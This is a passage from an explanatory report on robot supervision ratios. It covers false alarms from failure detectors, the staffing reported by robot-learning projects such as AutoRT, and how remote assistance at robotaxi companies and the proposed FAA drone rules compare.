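The same project's results on a real robot were less certain. The monitor raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts, but that was only one attempt out of eight. Part of the problem is how much of each failure gets recorded. In the larger test, failed attempts ran until time was up, and about 65% of the recorded images came after the failure had begun. When a supervisor stops a bad attempt at once to protect the equipment, the detector has less data on failure to learn from.

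Operators' interventions can be good training data. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), from the food-robotics company Chef Robotics, describes a detector trained on records of when operators took over a two-armed sandwich-making robot. In 24 test episodes, the detector flagged 95% of the mistakes before the operator took over, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. A version trained only on hand-labelled mistakes flagged 35%, with a median lead of 1.2 seconds.

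The predictions come 2.4 seconds ahead of the operator but, according to Sa and colleagues, still several seconds after the true failure. That lead would be valuable for the jug that falls after 10 seconds, but the predictions come far too late for an arm that will hit something in 0.6 seconds. Sa and colleagues tested only one task at one station.

Their 5% false-alarm rate also applies to each image, rather than to each attempt like the rates above. The software checks two images per second, so it would falsely flag about 7 of the 146 images in a typical 73-second attempt. The operator would hear fewer than seven alarms, because many would fall close together and the system can ignore brief spikes. But a 5% rate per image could still be far more disruptive than 5% per attempt.

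### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if robots rarely need help. If 10 of 1,000 episodes need help, a detector that catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others will produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

Real alarms = 10 × 90% = 9

False alarms = 990 × 5% = 49.5

If ten robots run one-minute episodes for 100 minutes, about 58 alarms sound, only 9 of them are real, and 1 failure goes unreported. The supervisor hears an alarm every 1.7 minutes on average, but a real one only every 11 minutes. If each check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor spends about a fifth of the time responding to alarms, mostly checking robots that are working normally.

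The next table applies the measured rates to the same 1,000 episodes. Its figures are accurate only if the rates stay the same when failures are rare, which is uncertain.

| Detector | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 1 |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, best result above | 99% | 3% | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0.1 |
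| Yu and colleagues, marbles | 98% | 9% | 10 | 87 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, mug | 78% | 18% | 8 | 174 | 4% | 2 |

Even for the detector that caught 99% of failures, three out of four alarms would be false. The mug detector would sound more than 180 alarms and miss two of the ten failures.

Training makes this worse, because as the robots need less help, a larger share of the alarms are false. Early on, when perhaps 20% of episodes need help, the detector in the invented example would sound 220 alarms, 180 of them real. Once only 0.1% need help, it would sound about 51, only one of them real. An operator who learned to trust the alarms in the first week could reasonably stop trusting them by the tenth week, even though the detector had not changed.

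A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would mean fewer false alarms but more missed failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests detectors at both permissive and cautious settings and recommends the cautious ones for real robots, because a missed failure could be unsafe or impossible to undo.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system with one detector for erratic movement and another for robots that move smoothly but make no progress. According to the paper, sounding an alarm whenever either detector fires can increase false alarms, and some failures may fit neither category.

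If two copies of the invented detector made independent errors, responding to an alarm from either one would catch 99% of failures, with about 97 false alarms per 1,000 episodes. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to two or three per 1,000 but catch only 81% of failures. A project could require agreement before calling someone to a stalled robot, and act on a single alarm when a failure might hurt someone. Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from either arrangement would be smaller.

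### Whether alarms raise the safe ratio

The case for alarms is strongest when one person has many robots. In the jug example, a supervisor who looked at each robot in turn caught 60% of slow hazards with five robots and 25% with twelve. Suppose a detector now flags 90% of these hazards early enough for the supervisor to respond. If the supervisor goes on looking around as before, they also catch some of the remaining 10%:

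Five robots: 90% + (10% × 60%) = 96%

Twelve robots: 90% + (10% × 25%) = 92.5%

Going from five robots to twelve would cut the share by 35 percentage points without alarms, but by only 3.5 points with them. The calculation assumes that alarms do not coincide. Qiao and colleagues suggest making overlaps rarer by staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that is waiting for help.

The main objection to alarms is that people who have one may stop watching, as the Uber operator did with a car that rarely needed her to intervene. A supervisor who looks up only when an alarm sounds will catch only the hazards that the detector catches. If the detector catches 90% of hazards, that is still better than the 60% a supervisor with five robots would catch without an alarm, but if it catches only half, the supervisor would do better without it. A supervisor who responds in time to only 60%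 of alarms, because most have turned out to be false, would catch 54% of hazards even with the 90% detector.

The 90% figure may also be optimistic for hazards. The detectors in these projects learned to recognise failed tasks or moments when operators stepped in. A robot that makes a sandwich but pushes a jug off the table with its elbow has still completed its task, so the detector is unlikely to flag the hazard unless operators have stepped in at similar moments before.

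Defenders of alarms can reply that constant watching doesn't work well either. In the ThriftyDAgger project, Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots. In one condition, people watched continuously and decided when to help. In the others, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. When ThriftyDAgger triggered the requests, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 under constant watching.

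However, the requests had to be well timed. With one older method, the robots asked for help more than twice as often as under ThriftyDAgger and completed only 3.0 tasks, fewer than when people watched continuously. With another, they completed as many tasks as when people watched. The study counted completed tasks, so it supports using alarms to get more work from three robots, but it does not show that people playing cards would prevent more accidents than people watching continuously.

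It is better to make the robot stop when the alarm sounds. The supervisor then doesn't have to respond within seconds, and if they are busy or doubt the alarm, the result is lost data rather than a broken jug. In the invented case, if each of the 58 alarms stopped a robot for two minutes, the fleet would lose about 117 minutes for every 1,000 minutes of work. That loss might be acceptable for a robot that handles glass, but it would be wasteful for one that handles foam blocks.

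Stopping a robot works only if the alarm comes early enough and standing still is safe. A stopped arm may be holding a pan over a hot stove. An automatic stop also does nothing about hazards the detector misses, so someone still has to look for those. In *HELP*, Zhai and colleagues let either a predictive model or the Floor Operator trigger a takeover. Watching the robots remains part of the operator's job, though the operator may pay less attention because the model is there.

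Before assigning more robots to each person, a project could stage hazards to test both its alarms and its supervisors, including while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. If a detector catches 95% of failed grasps but only 40% of falling jugs, it might justify more robots per person on productivity grounds, but the supervisor would still have to watch nearly as closely as before to keep the work safe.

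## Ratios reported by robot-learning projects

Robot-learning researchers usually report how many robots they ran and how many attempts the robots made, but less often how many people supervised them. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT project, which did report this, each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots at once in office buildings where other people could walk around freely.

### The AutoRT figure

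Ahn and colleagues report that one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. The stationary robots were easier to supervise because they had a smaller range of motion.

Both figures count robots running per person on shift, not per person holding a stop control. Ahn and colleagues don't say whether supervisors carried a stop button, though carrying one made a large difference in the earlier jug example.

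A summary by Ahn and colleagues on Google DeepMind's website mentions over 50 robots, which is the total used over seven months, not the number running at once. The paper thanks 16 people for help with data collection, testing and supervision, and seven others for setting up and maintaining the robots. Dividing the 53 robots by these 23 people gives 2.3 robots per person, but some of the people may have helped for a week and others for the whole project.

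The robots made about 77,000 attempts in four buildings. Nearly all of them used a script.

| Method | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% | 15,400 |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% | 2,500 |
| Learned policy | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 44 |

The simple script lowered the gripper to an object, closed the gripper, lifted the object 25 centimetres and stopped. It also stopped if it could not find the object. A supervisor could soon learn what this routine looked like and would notice anything else. Ahn and colleagues ran the learned policy less often because it rarely succeeded.

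The ratio of three to five robots per person is therefore mostly evidence about supervising robots that repeat a known movement. It is weak evidence about supervising the same number under a learned policy, especially one that changes during the shift. Driving was probably harder to watch than picking, since each robot also chose a destination and drove there through an occupied building.

### How staffing shaped the data

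At the start of each episode, software chose one of the three methods at random, with odds that depended mainly on the number of robots per person. With three robots per person, it chose teleoperation less than a third of the time, because one person can teleoperate only one robot at a time. The team wanted at least as much teleoperated data as one person with one robot would produce. They got slightly more, because a robot could drive to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to reset the old one.

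This was an efficient use of staff, but the line-of-sight rule doesn't ensure that anyone is watching the other robots while a supervisor teleoperates one. A second person on the same floor could watch them, but Ahn and colleagues don't report how often supervisors worked alone.

After each episode in a pilot study, the robot read out a score for how unusual the recording was, and the supervisor had the additional job of rearranging the scene to raise it. The resulting scenes included crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects balanced on chairs. They gave the project more varied data but made it harder to predict what a robot might knock over.

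### Written rules for choosing tasks

AutoRT's language model worked under a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. Under the first group of rules, adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a robot may not injure a person, must protect itself, and must obey orders that don't conflict with the first two rules. Asimov put obedience ahead of self-preservation, but they reversed the order because people were more likely to endanger these robots than the robots were to endanger people. They also dropped Asimov's clause forbidding a robot to allow harm through inaction.

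The other rules are more practical. The robot must not attempt tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. It must not lift anything heavier than a book or try anything that needs two arms.

The model applied the rules when it proposed tasks and again when it checked them. To test this, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the check were safe and feasible. With the rules at both steps, 25 of 30 were, so one in six approved tasks was still unsafe or infeasible.

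The check did better in ordinary scenes than it did overall. All 14 unsuitable tasks that it missed in the sample described earlier were meant for teleoperation, where the prompt had asked for something more creative than picking and placing, so none reached a robot that would have acted on its own.

Written rules can cover only the dangers someone thought to include. Ahn and colleagues say their safety rules discourage handling fragile objects, but the rules they printed don't mention fragile objects. One example in the prompt allows a teleoperator to empty a kettle into a potted plant. In one test scene, the model barred a robot from moving a fire extinguisher because it was too heavy, but allowed a teleoperator to rotate it to check the label.

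Rules about tasks also can't control how the robot carries them out, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not follow its prompt. They therefore removed unsafe objects from the area and kept each robot within set driving bounds, in addition to using the force limit and stop button. Removing the objects may have improved safety more than the written rules did, because a robot can't cut anyone if there are no knives in the area.

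### What the ratio shows about safety

AutoRT shows that a large company ran robots at this ratio for months in occupied buildings and considered it workable. It is much weaker evidence that the ratio was safe. Ahn and colleagues don't report how many times a robot hit something, paused because of excessive force or needed a supervisor to stop it. They also didn't compare different ratios or test how many hazards their supervisors noticed.

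The range of three to five robots per person covers quite different levels of protection. Under the assumptions of the jug example, a supervisor would catch every slow hazard with three robots, 60% with five and 38% with eight. Those hazards are invented, and eight stationary robots may well cause fewer of them than five mobile ones. But someone who cites the range as a safe standard should be able to say which end they mean, and the published data don't help them choose.

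### Arms in laboratories

Before AutoRT, most autonomous data collection took place in laboratories. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, with between 6 and 14 arms running at any given time. These figures don't include the number of people attending the arms, so they aren't supervision ratios.

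The seven arms of the later QT-Opt project each averaged about one grasp attempt every five seconds. If all seven ran together, they made about 85 attempts a minute, far too many for a person to label. Manual labeling was unnecessary because a robot can detect automatically whether it is holding something. One of the two surveys called *Physical AI* gives this as the reason that early large-scale collection focused on grasping.

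The other *Physical AI* survey reports that QT-Opt's arms started with scripted policies and switched to learned ones once success reached 50%. Some of the data therefore came from movements that engineers had written, as with AutoRT. The survey also describes RoboCat, in which learned programs judged success and reset the scene while human operators started and ended collection. The survey recommends counting the remaining resetting and supervision work in the cost of the data.

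Ahn and colleagues say this earlier work, including the multi-task project MT-Opt, mostly took place in constrained laboratory environments. That setting limits the possible harm. An arm fixed above a bin can damage its gripper, the bin or the objects, but it can't move around the building. If people stay out of reach while it runs, a supervisor who misses a fault will probably lose only some data or equipment. The huge number of grasps shows that the robots could practise with little help, but it shouldn't be used as evidence about robots that share a room with people.

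### Waste sorting in offices

*Deep RL at Scale* (2023) describes a setting much closer to AutoRT's. Over 24 months, 23 mobile robots in three office buildings learned to sort recyclables and trash. The training data came to 9,527 robot-hours.

Spread evenly, that is 414 hours per robot, or about 52 eight-hour days in two years. The robots may have run at other times without adding to the training data, but the total suggests that far fewer than 23 were usually collecting data at once. Suppose, for example, that four people worked on the floor and six robots ran on a typical day. Dividing the whole fleet by the staff would give nearly 6 robots per person, but the actual supervision ratio would be 1.5.

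Mobile robots in an office can also meet people who don't know what the robots are about to do. Waste adds another difficulty because nobody can inspect every object before it goes into the bin. The project tested its robots on objects they hadn't seen before, which is a sensible test of learning but also a reason for the supervisor to watch more closely. A project like this would need to report who was near the robots and who could stop them before anyone could compare its safety with that of laboratory arms.

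### What "autonomous" leaves out

Researchers often describe newer systems as autonomous or as needing minimal supervision, but these terms don't specify how many robots each person supervised. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) describes SOAR, a system for "fully autonomous large scale data collection" that doubled the performance of the policy it started with. Autonomous here means that the data didn't come from a person steering the robot, though someone may still have been watching it.

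Ahn and colleagues used the phrase "minimal human supervision" to mean one person for every three to five mobile robots. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a Google DeepMind project in which one operator could monitor "multiple robots". A model estimated how many steps remained before the robot completed its task. The policy received a reward when the estimate fell, and the software ended the episode as a success when the estimate came close to zero. The operator could also end an episode by hand, for instance if a robot's station had got into a bad state.

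This system removes most of the labelling, so the operator has more time to watch. On one set of tabletop tasks, 10% more robot time spent practising raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Results like this give projects a strong reason to move people from teleoperation to supervision, which makes it more important to know how many robots "multiple" means.

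AutoEval's figures measure hands-on human time, so they don't give a supervision ratio either. Zhou and colleagues have also opened two test cells to which anyone can submit a policy online. The people responsible for those robots may not know how a new policy will move, so they have to rely on the restricted workspace for protection rather than on the supervisor's experience.

### Fleets that learn from corrections

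In other recent projects, people correct the robots during the work, so someone has to notice when a correction is needed. *SOP* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese robotics company AgiBot that trained one policy on ten two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. The main text gives the number of robots on each task but not the number of operators.

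The unreported number of operators affects how to read the project's main result on fleet size. In a test with groceries alone, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used 287 robot-minutes in total, 65% more than the single robot. The published times don't show whether each robot had its own operator, in which case human time also rose by 65%, or one operator looked after all four, in which case it fell by 59%.

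The project's output figures also exclude the time people spent resetting scenes. This is fair for comparing policies, since it applied to all of them, but it leaves out part of the supervisor's workload.

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes 16 AgiBot robots. Four restocked shelves, and the other 12 worked in groups of three, making tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packing shoes. The longer tasks usually took three to five minutes, and operators took over whenever they judged it necessary. The project grouped its robots by task, so the group sizes don't establish that each operator supervised three or four robots. Some tasks may also have needed closer watching, since a robot pouring drinks can make more of a mess than one packing shoes.

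HELP reports a ratio of six robots per person on shift, but the number per person able to stop a robot is harder to work out. Zhai and colleagues gave the Floor Operator a portable Bluetooth keyboard that can take any robot out of autonomous control and put it on standby for the Teleoperator. If the keyboard counts as a stop control, the Floor Operator has one for all 12 robots.

It is a convenient way to call for help, but it isn't equivalent to an emergency stop. The signal travels over a wireless link and through a server, and a fault in either could delay or lose it. Zhai and colleagues present it as a tool for collecting corrections, not for preventing injuries.

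The Floor Operator also resets scenes to situations where the policy often fails, because corrections there are the most useful. This should make the robots fail more often than in ordinary use, so the same ratio might be easier to manage during routine work.

The smallest physical fleets described earlier, the real arms in the Fleet-DAgger test and Genie Centurion's sandwich-making robots, had only two robots per person. None of these projects set out to find the highest safe ratio, so their ratios differ mostly because the teams wanted to test different things.

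### One project, three workloads

*Learning from Fleet Experience* has the largest fleet in this section, with 96 robots. The operators did not correct the robots' movements during the main run, and the account of that run doesn't include the number of operators.

Even if the ratio for that run were known, it would not represent the whole project, because people had to train the policy with demonstrations and corrections before the robots could practise alone. For the phone-packaging task, people controlled the robot in 58.4% of the recorded frames from the correction stage, or about 35 minutes per hour of recording. At that rate, one person could keep up with at most 1.7 robots, even with perfect timing and no other duties. The recordings include only successful attempts, so the figure for all attempts may differ.

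The human share fell to 4.5%, or 2.7 minutes per hour, in a later batch of recordings that the researchers collected to test a rival training method, and to zero in the 96-robot run. The same task therefore went from needing more than half of a person's time to needing no takeovers, although it still needed labels and resets.

| Stage of phone-packaging work | Human control, share of recorded frames | Minutes per recorded hour |
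|---|---|---|
| Training with corrections | 58.4% | 35 |
| Later batch for a rival method | 4.5% | 2.7 |
| 96-robot run | 0% | 0 |

The shares also varied by task. In the later batches, people controlled 2.4% of frames for arranging flowers but 21% for assembling a stool. A person who could comfortably help ten robots arrange flowers would have had far too much to do helping ten robots assemble stools.

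There is also weak evidence that a fleet can grow too large for its supervisors. When people corrected the robots, policies trained with four or eight robots succeeded in 80% of stool-assembly trials, but the one trained with 16 succeeded in only 63%. The researchers suggest that larger fleets may have stopped helping partly because people can monitor and correct only so many robots. Changes in the data are another possible reason. Each policy had 120 test trials, so luck in testing is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but one training run might have gone worse than the others. The result would be much more useful if the number of operators were reported.

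### Teleoperation centres

Some workplaces with many robots and many workers use one-to-one teleoperation, where each worker controls one robot rather than supervising several. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day operating a robot remotely to pour the same cup of coffee.

*日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I'm a 'teacher' for robots"), a Chinese report from 钛媒体 in October 2026, describes similar jobs. Workers repeat tasks such as folding clothes, making beds, washing dishes and labelling parcels. Some wear a virtual-reality headset and control a real robot. Others use a handheld gripper that records their movements without a robot, or wear a camera that films the task from their point of view.

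The number of robots per worker at such a centre doesn't measure supervision. For example, a hypothetical centre might have 100 workers and 40 robots. Forty workers are each busy controlling one robot, and the other 60 use handheld grippers or cameras and aren't watching any robots. The ratio of 0.4 robots per worker would wrongly suggest exceptionally close supervision.

A centre could later use the same robots for autonomous practice and assign several to each worker. The workers would then have a very different job, even if the staff and equipment looked the same.

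### The projects side by side

The table leaves out the teleoperation centres. A dash means only that there is no figure or description to enter, not that the project had no safeguards or accidents.

| Project and year | Robots running | People | Duties | Setting | Safeguards | Incidents or interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, 2016 | 6–14 arms | — | — | Laboratory | — | — |
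| QT-Opt, 2018 | 7 arms | — | — | Laboratory bins | — | — |
| *Deep RL at Scale*, 2023 | 23 in fleet; number at once — | — | — | Three office buildings | — | — |
| AutoRT, Ahn and colleagues, 2024 | Over 20 at peak | 1 per 3–5 mobile or up to 8 stationary robots | Watching, teleoperation, occasional resets | Offices, kitchens, cafeterias | Task rules, driving bounds, force pause, stop button, line of sight | 14 unsuitable tasks refused by teleoperators in a sample of 259; no accident count |
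| SOAR, 2024 | — | — | — | Real-world collection | — | — |
| AutoEval, Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Two public test cells | On call | Fixing failed resets and faults | Small arms | Restricted workspace | 3 interventions in a 24-hour test |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, 2025 | "Multiple" | 1 | Monitoring, ending episodes | Tabletop tasks | Manual end to an episode | — |
| *SOP*, 2026 | 10 | — | Corrections, resets | Groceries, laundry, boxes | — | Corrections, number — |
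| *Learning While Deploying*, 2026 | 16 | — | Corrections | Shelves, drinks, shoe packing | — | Corrections, number — |
| HELP, Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | 12 | 2 | One teleoperates; one watches and resets | Robot floor | Robot locked during resets | Takeovers, number — |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 2026 | 96 in run; 65 moving on average | — | Labelling, safety monitoring, resets | Tabletop tasks at one site | — | 30 equipment faults |

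Of the 30 faults in the last entry, 19 began with computers or networks, nine with robot hardware and two with robots that weren't ready. The researchers recorded them to find out how much robot time the project lost, which was 1.3%. No category covers collisions or near misses, so the list can't show how often the robots endangered anyone.

### What the missing incident counts hide

If a paper doesn't mention accidents, readers can't tell whether the project had none or its researchers didn't think minor ones were worth reporting. Projects that went well may also be more likely to be published, since a team that abandoned a fleet after an accident would have less to write about.

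Even an explicit statement that nobody was hurt would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If AutoRT had reported no injuries in its 77,000 episodes, the usual statistical rule would show with 95% confidence only that injuries happen less often than about once in 26,000 episodes. The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* completed 9,834 episodes in one day, so at one injury per 26,000 episodes it would hurt someone every two or three working days. The two projects used different robots in different settings, so this isn't a prediction, but 77,000 episodes without an injury couldn't rule out injuries nearly that frequent.

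Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can provide useful evidence sooner, especially if the project also records what stopped the robot. For example, two floors might each have five robots per person and no injuries in a year. On the first, supervisors stopped 40 dangerous movements and automatic limits stopped two. On the second, supervisors stopped two and automatic limits stopped 40. Giving each supervisor more robots would be much riskier on the first floor, where supervisors stopped nearly all the dangerous movements, but the injury records alone would not show this difference.

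A low number of human stops could mean that there were few hazards or that the supervisors missed most of them. Robot-learning projects already record their robots' attempts on video, so a project could have someone review a random sample for near misses and compare the results with the supervisors' log. If reviewers found 20 dangerous movements in 2,000 episodes, and supervisors had stepped in during 12 of those movements, the supervisors would have caught about 60%.

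The project would also need a camera covering the whole floor, because the robots' own cameras might miss a person standing behind the robots. With only 20 events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. But even such a rough figure would be better evidence of a ratio's safety than the number of robots, the number of episodes and the length of the project combined.

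## Ratios and rules for robotaxis, drones and industrial robots

Commercial fleets use far fewer people per machine than any of these robot-learning projects. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, while each AutoRT supervisor had three to five mobile robots. But Waymo's staff respond to requests for guidance from cars that handle their own safety, which is very different from supervising robots that may not.

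### Advising, driving and stopping

A remote worker may be able to advise a vehicle, drive it or stop it. The vehicle's software determines whether and how to follow advice. A remote driver controls the steering and speed, so they can handle only one vehicle at a time. The ability to stop a vehicle is most similar to a robot supervisor's stop control, and it prevents harm only if the worker is watching at the right moment.

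In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven said the main job was to give advice. In the reply from the self-driving truck company Aurora, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that its staff can give a truck information but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

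Waymo's staff respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and the next available person responds, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the person then takes a request from another car. In most cases the car's software resolves the problem before anyone replies.

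Some companies give their staff more control. Tesla says in its letter that remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Motional's staff can direct a car to stop, and the car's software carries out the manoeuvre. Even there, contact normally begins with a request from the car, so nobody is there to catch a hazard the car has missed.

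Working hours differ between staff who answer occasional questions and those who watch continuously. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, whereas Uber limited its test drivers to four hours in the driving seat after the Tempe crash. A 12-hour shift may be tolerable for answering occasional questions, but it would be a poor schedule for someone watching a robot closely enough to notice a falling jug.

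### Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per person

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave unusually complete figures on remote assistance in 2023. Gizmodo reported that Cruise typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. A car was in contact with an assistant for 2–4% of its time on the road, and a session began about every four to five miles.

The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, replied that this was how often the cars requested help, not how often they received it. A company spokesperson added that cars often requested help before it was certain they would need it. The difference between requests and interventions matters for judging how autonomous the cars were, but it matters less for staffing, since a request can occupy a person even if the car then continues without help.

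An assistant covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time would be busy for roughly 30% of the shift (15 × 2%). With 20 cars at 4%, the assistant would be busy for 80% of it, above the 70% level at which Cummings and Mitchell's sources found that people performed worse. If the cars averaged 12 miles per hour (an invented figure), a session every 4.5 miles would mean one about every 22 minutes, and if sessions took up 3% of the time, each would last about 40 seconds.

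In the fan-out formula, Cruise's cars had a long neglect time and a short interaction time, so the ratio was reasonable for keeping cars moving. A car waiting for an answer might block a street, which is a nuisance and occasionally more serious, but it did not rely on the assistant to brake for a pedestrian.

### What Waymo's numbers show

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's 70 agents as overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per person. This overstates how many cars each agent supervises, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives 3,000 as the size of the fleet, and some of those cars are charging, being cleaned or parked. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

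Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate of how many of its cars are on the road at an average moment. Together, the cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. Dividing this by a car's average speed, including stops, gives the number on the road. The speeds below are assumptions.

| Assumed average speed | Cars on the road | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 miles per hour | 1,980 | 28 |
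| 15 miles per hour | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 miles per hour | 1,190 | 17 |

On these assumptions, Waymo's ratio in early 2026 was roughly the same as Cruise's in 2023, perhaps a little higher. It would be higher on a busy evening, when more cars are out. The 70 agents also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary questions.

Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles doesn't show how often the cars request help, although the website Human Progress argues from it that they must be handling the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. Each agent covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. If Waymo's cars sent a request every 4.5 miles, as Cruise's did, each agent would receive one every 48 seconds, which is a heavy load but possible if most answers take a few seconds. The ratio does show that the agents aren't secretly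 driving the cars, because nobody can drive 20 cars at once.

To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars request help, but it says only that the rate per mile has fallen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, complains that all seven companies refused to give him this figure. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

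According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the requirement. Because the ratio was set partly to protect jobs, it is weak evidence of how many vehicles one person can safely handle.

### Delays and bad advice

Unlike a supervisor on the floor, a remote helper has to work with a delay, because pictures and commands take time to travel. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. It also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote advice.

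At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. If a robot supervisor worked over the same connection, the two delays would take 0.38 of the 0.6 seconds in the earlier collision example, leaving 0.22 seconds for the person to react and the arm to stop. Delays that hardly matter when choosing a lane matter a great deal in an emergency stop, which is one reason to give robot supervisors a stop control that doesn't depend on a remote link.

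Remote agents can also give wrong advice, and the car's software can fail to catch it. Every company assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous suggestions, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens. An agent who has spent a few seconds on a car's situation may well miss something that a person who had been following it would know.

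Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A robot-learning project could similarly pause some of its arms whenever the supervisor falls behind, instead of keeping a fixed ratio all day.

### Drones without a fixed number

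The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been writing a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. It published a proposal in August 2025 and has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under government review on 3 December, so its terms may still change.

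The proposal moves responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would answer for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones. As Nilsson (2025) summarizes the proposal in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The summary gives no number of drones per person.

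The proposal does cap how many drones a company can fly at once under the simpler of two kinds of approval. DRONELIFE (2025) lists caps of 100 for package delivery and 25 for farming, surveying and government-related work. These caps apply to the whole company and don't set how many drones each person may supervise. A company flying 100 delivery drones could assign 20 to each of five coordinators or five to each of 20 coordinators.

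The reference to emergencies is the most useful part for other kinds of robot. A coordinator may have almost nothing to do in ordinary flight, but in a sudden storm every drone may need a decision at once, as happened to the OFFSET commander whose drones began to fall in strong wind. A company that took the wording seriously would set its ratio by how many drones a coordinator could handle in such an emergency. The equivalent on a robot floor is a faulty policy update that makes every arm misbehave at once, and a supervisor who copes easily with ten arms on a normal day might not cope with that.

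The FAA's reasoning depends on the drones protecting themselves. DroneXL (2025) quotes the proposal as saying that the industry has come to rely on technology, rather than human intervention, for safe flight. This works only for dangers the technology can detect. Under the proposal, drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but many aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drones. The FAA reopened public comment on these right-of-way rules in January 2026, and Ryan notes that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. A similar limit applies to robot arms, since the people who walk past them do not broadcast their position.

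### Why these ratios do not transfer

Robotaxi staff can cover so many cars because the cars don't need them in an emergency. The software steers and brakes, and if it loses contact, it is designed to find a safe place to stop. Waymo tests each software release, and in its letter it reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers have in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars can be left alone between requests for help.

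A learning robot has no such record, and its policy may have changed an hour ago. Its supervisor has to catch whatever the protective stops miss, so copying Waymo's ratio would remove that human protection without the automatic protection that replaced it at Waymo.

A robotaxi still in testing is a better comparison for a learning robot. Uber went back to two people per car after the Tempe crash. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Motional's vehicles still typically run with a person on board, as well as remote staff. Companies reached high ratios after showing that their software could manage hazards alone, and robot-learning projects are usually far from showing that.

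A robot arm can do much less damage than a car. A 2,000-kilogram car at 25 miles per hour has about 125,000 joules of kinetic energy. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts, travelling at 0.5 metres per second, has 1.25 joules, or a hundred-thousandth as much. An arm can also usually stop safely where it is, while a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash.

This is a good argument for some robots. If a slow arm handles foam blocks behind a barrier, a missed hazard damages a gripper at worst, and one person could reasonably be responsible for dozens of arms, perhaps more machines than a Waymo agent has. But this would be justified by how little harm the arms can do, which a project has to establish from its own tools, objects and layout. The argument is weaker for an arm that handles knives or hot pans, and for a heavy mobile robot in a busy corridor.

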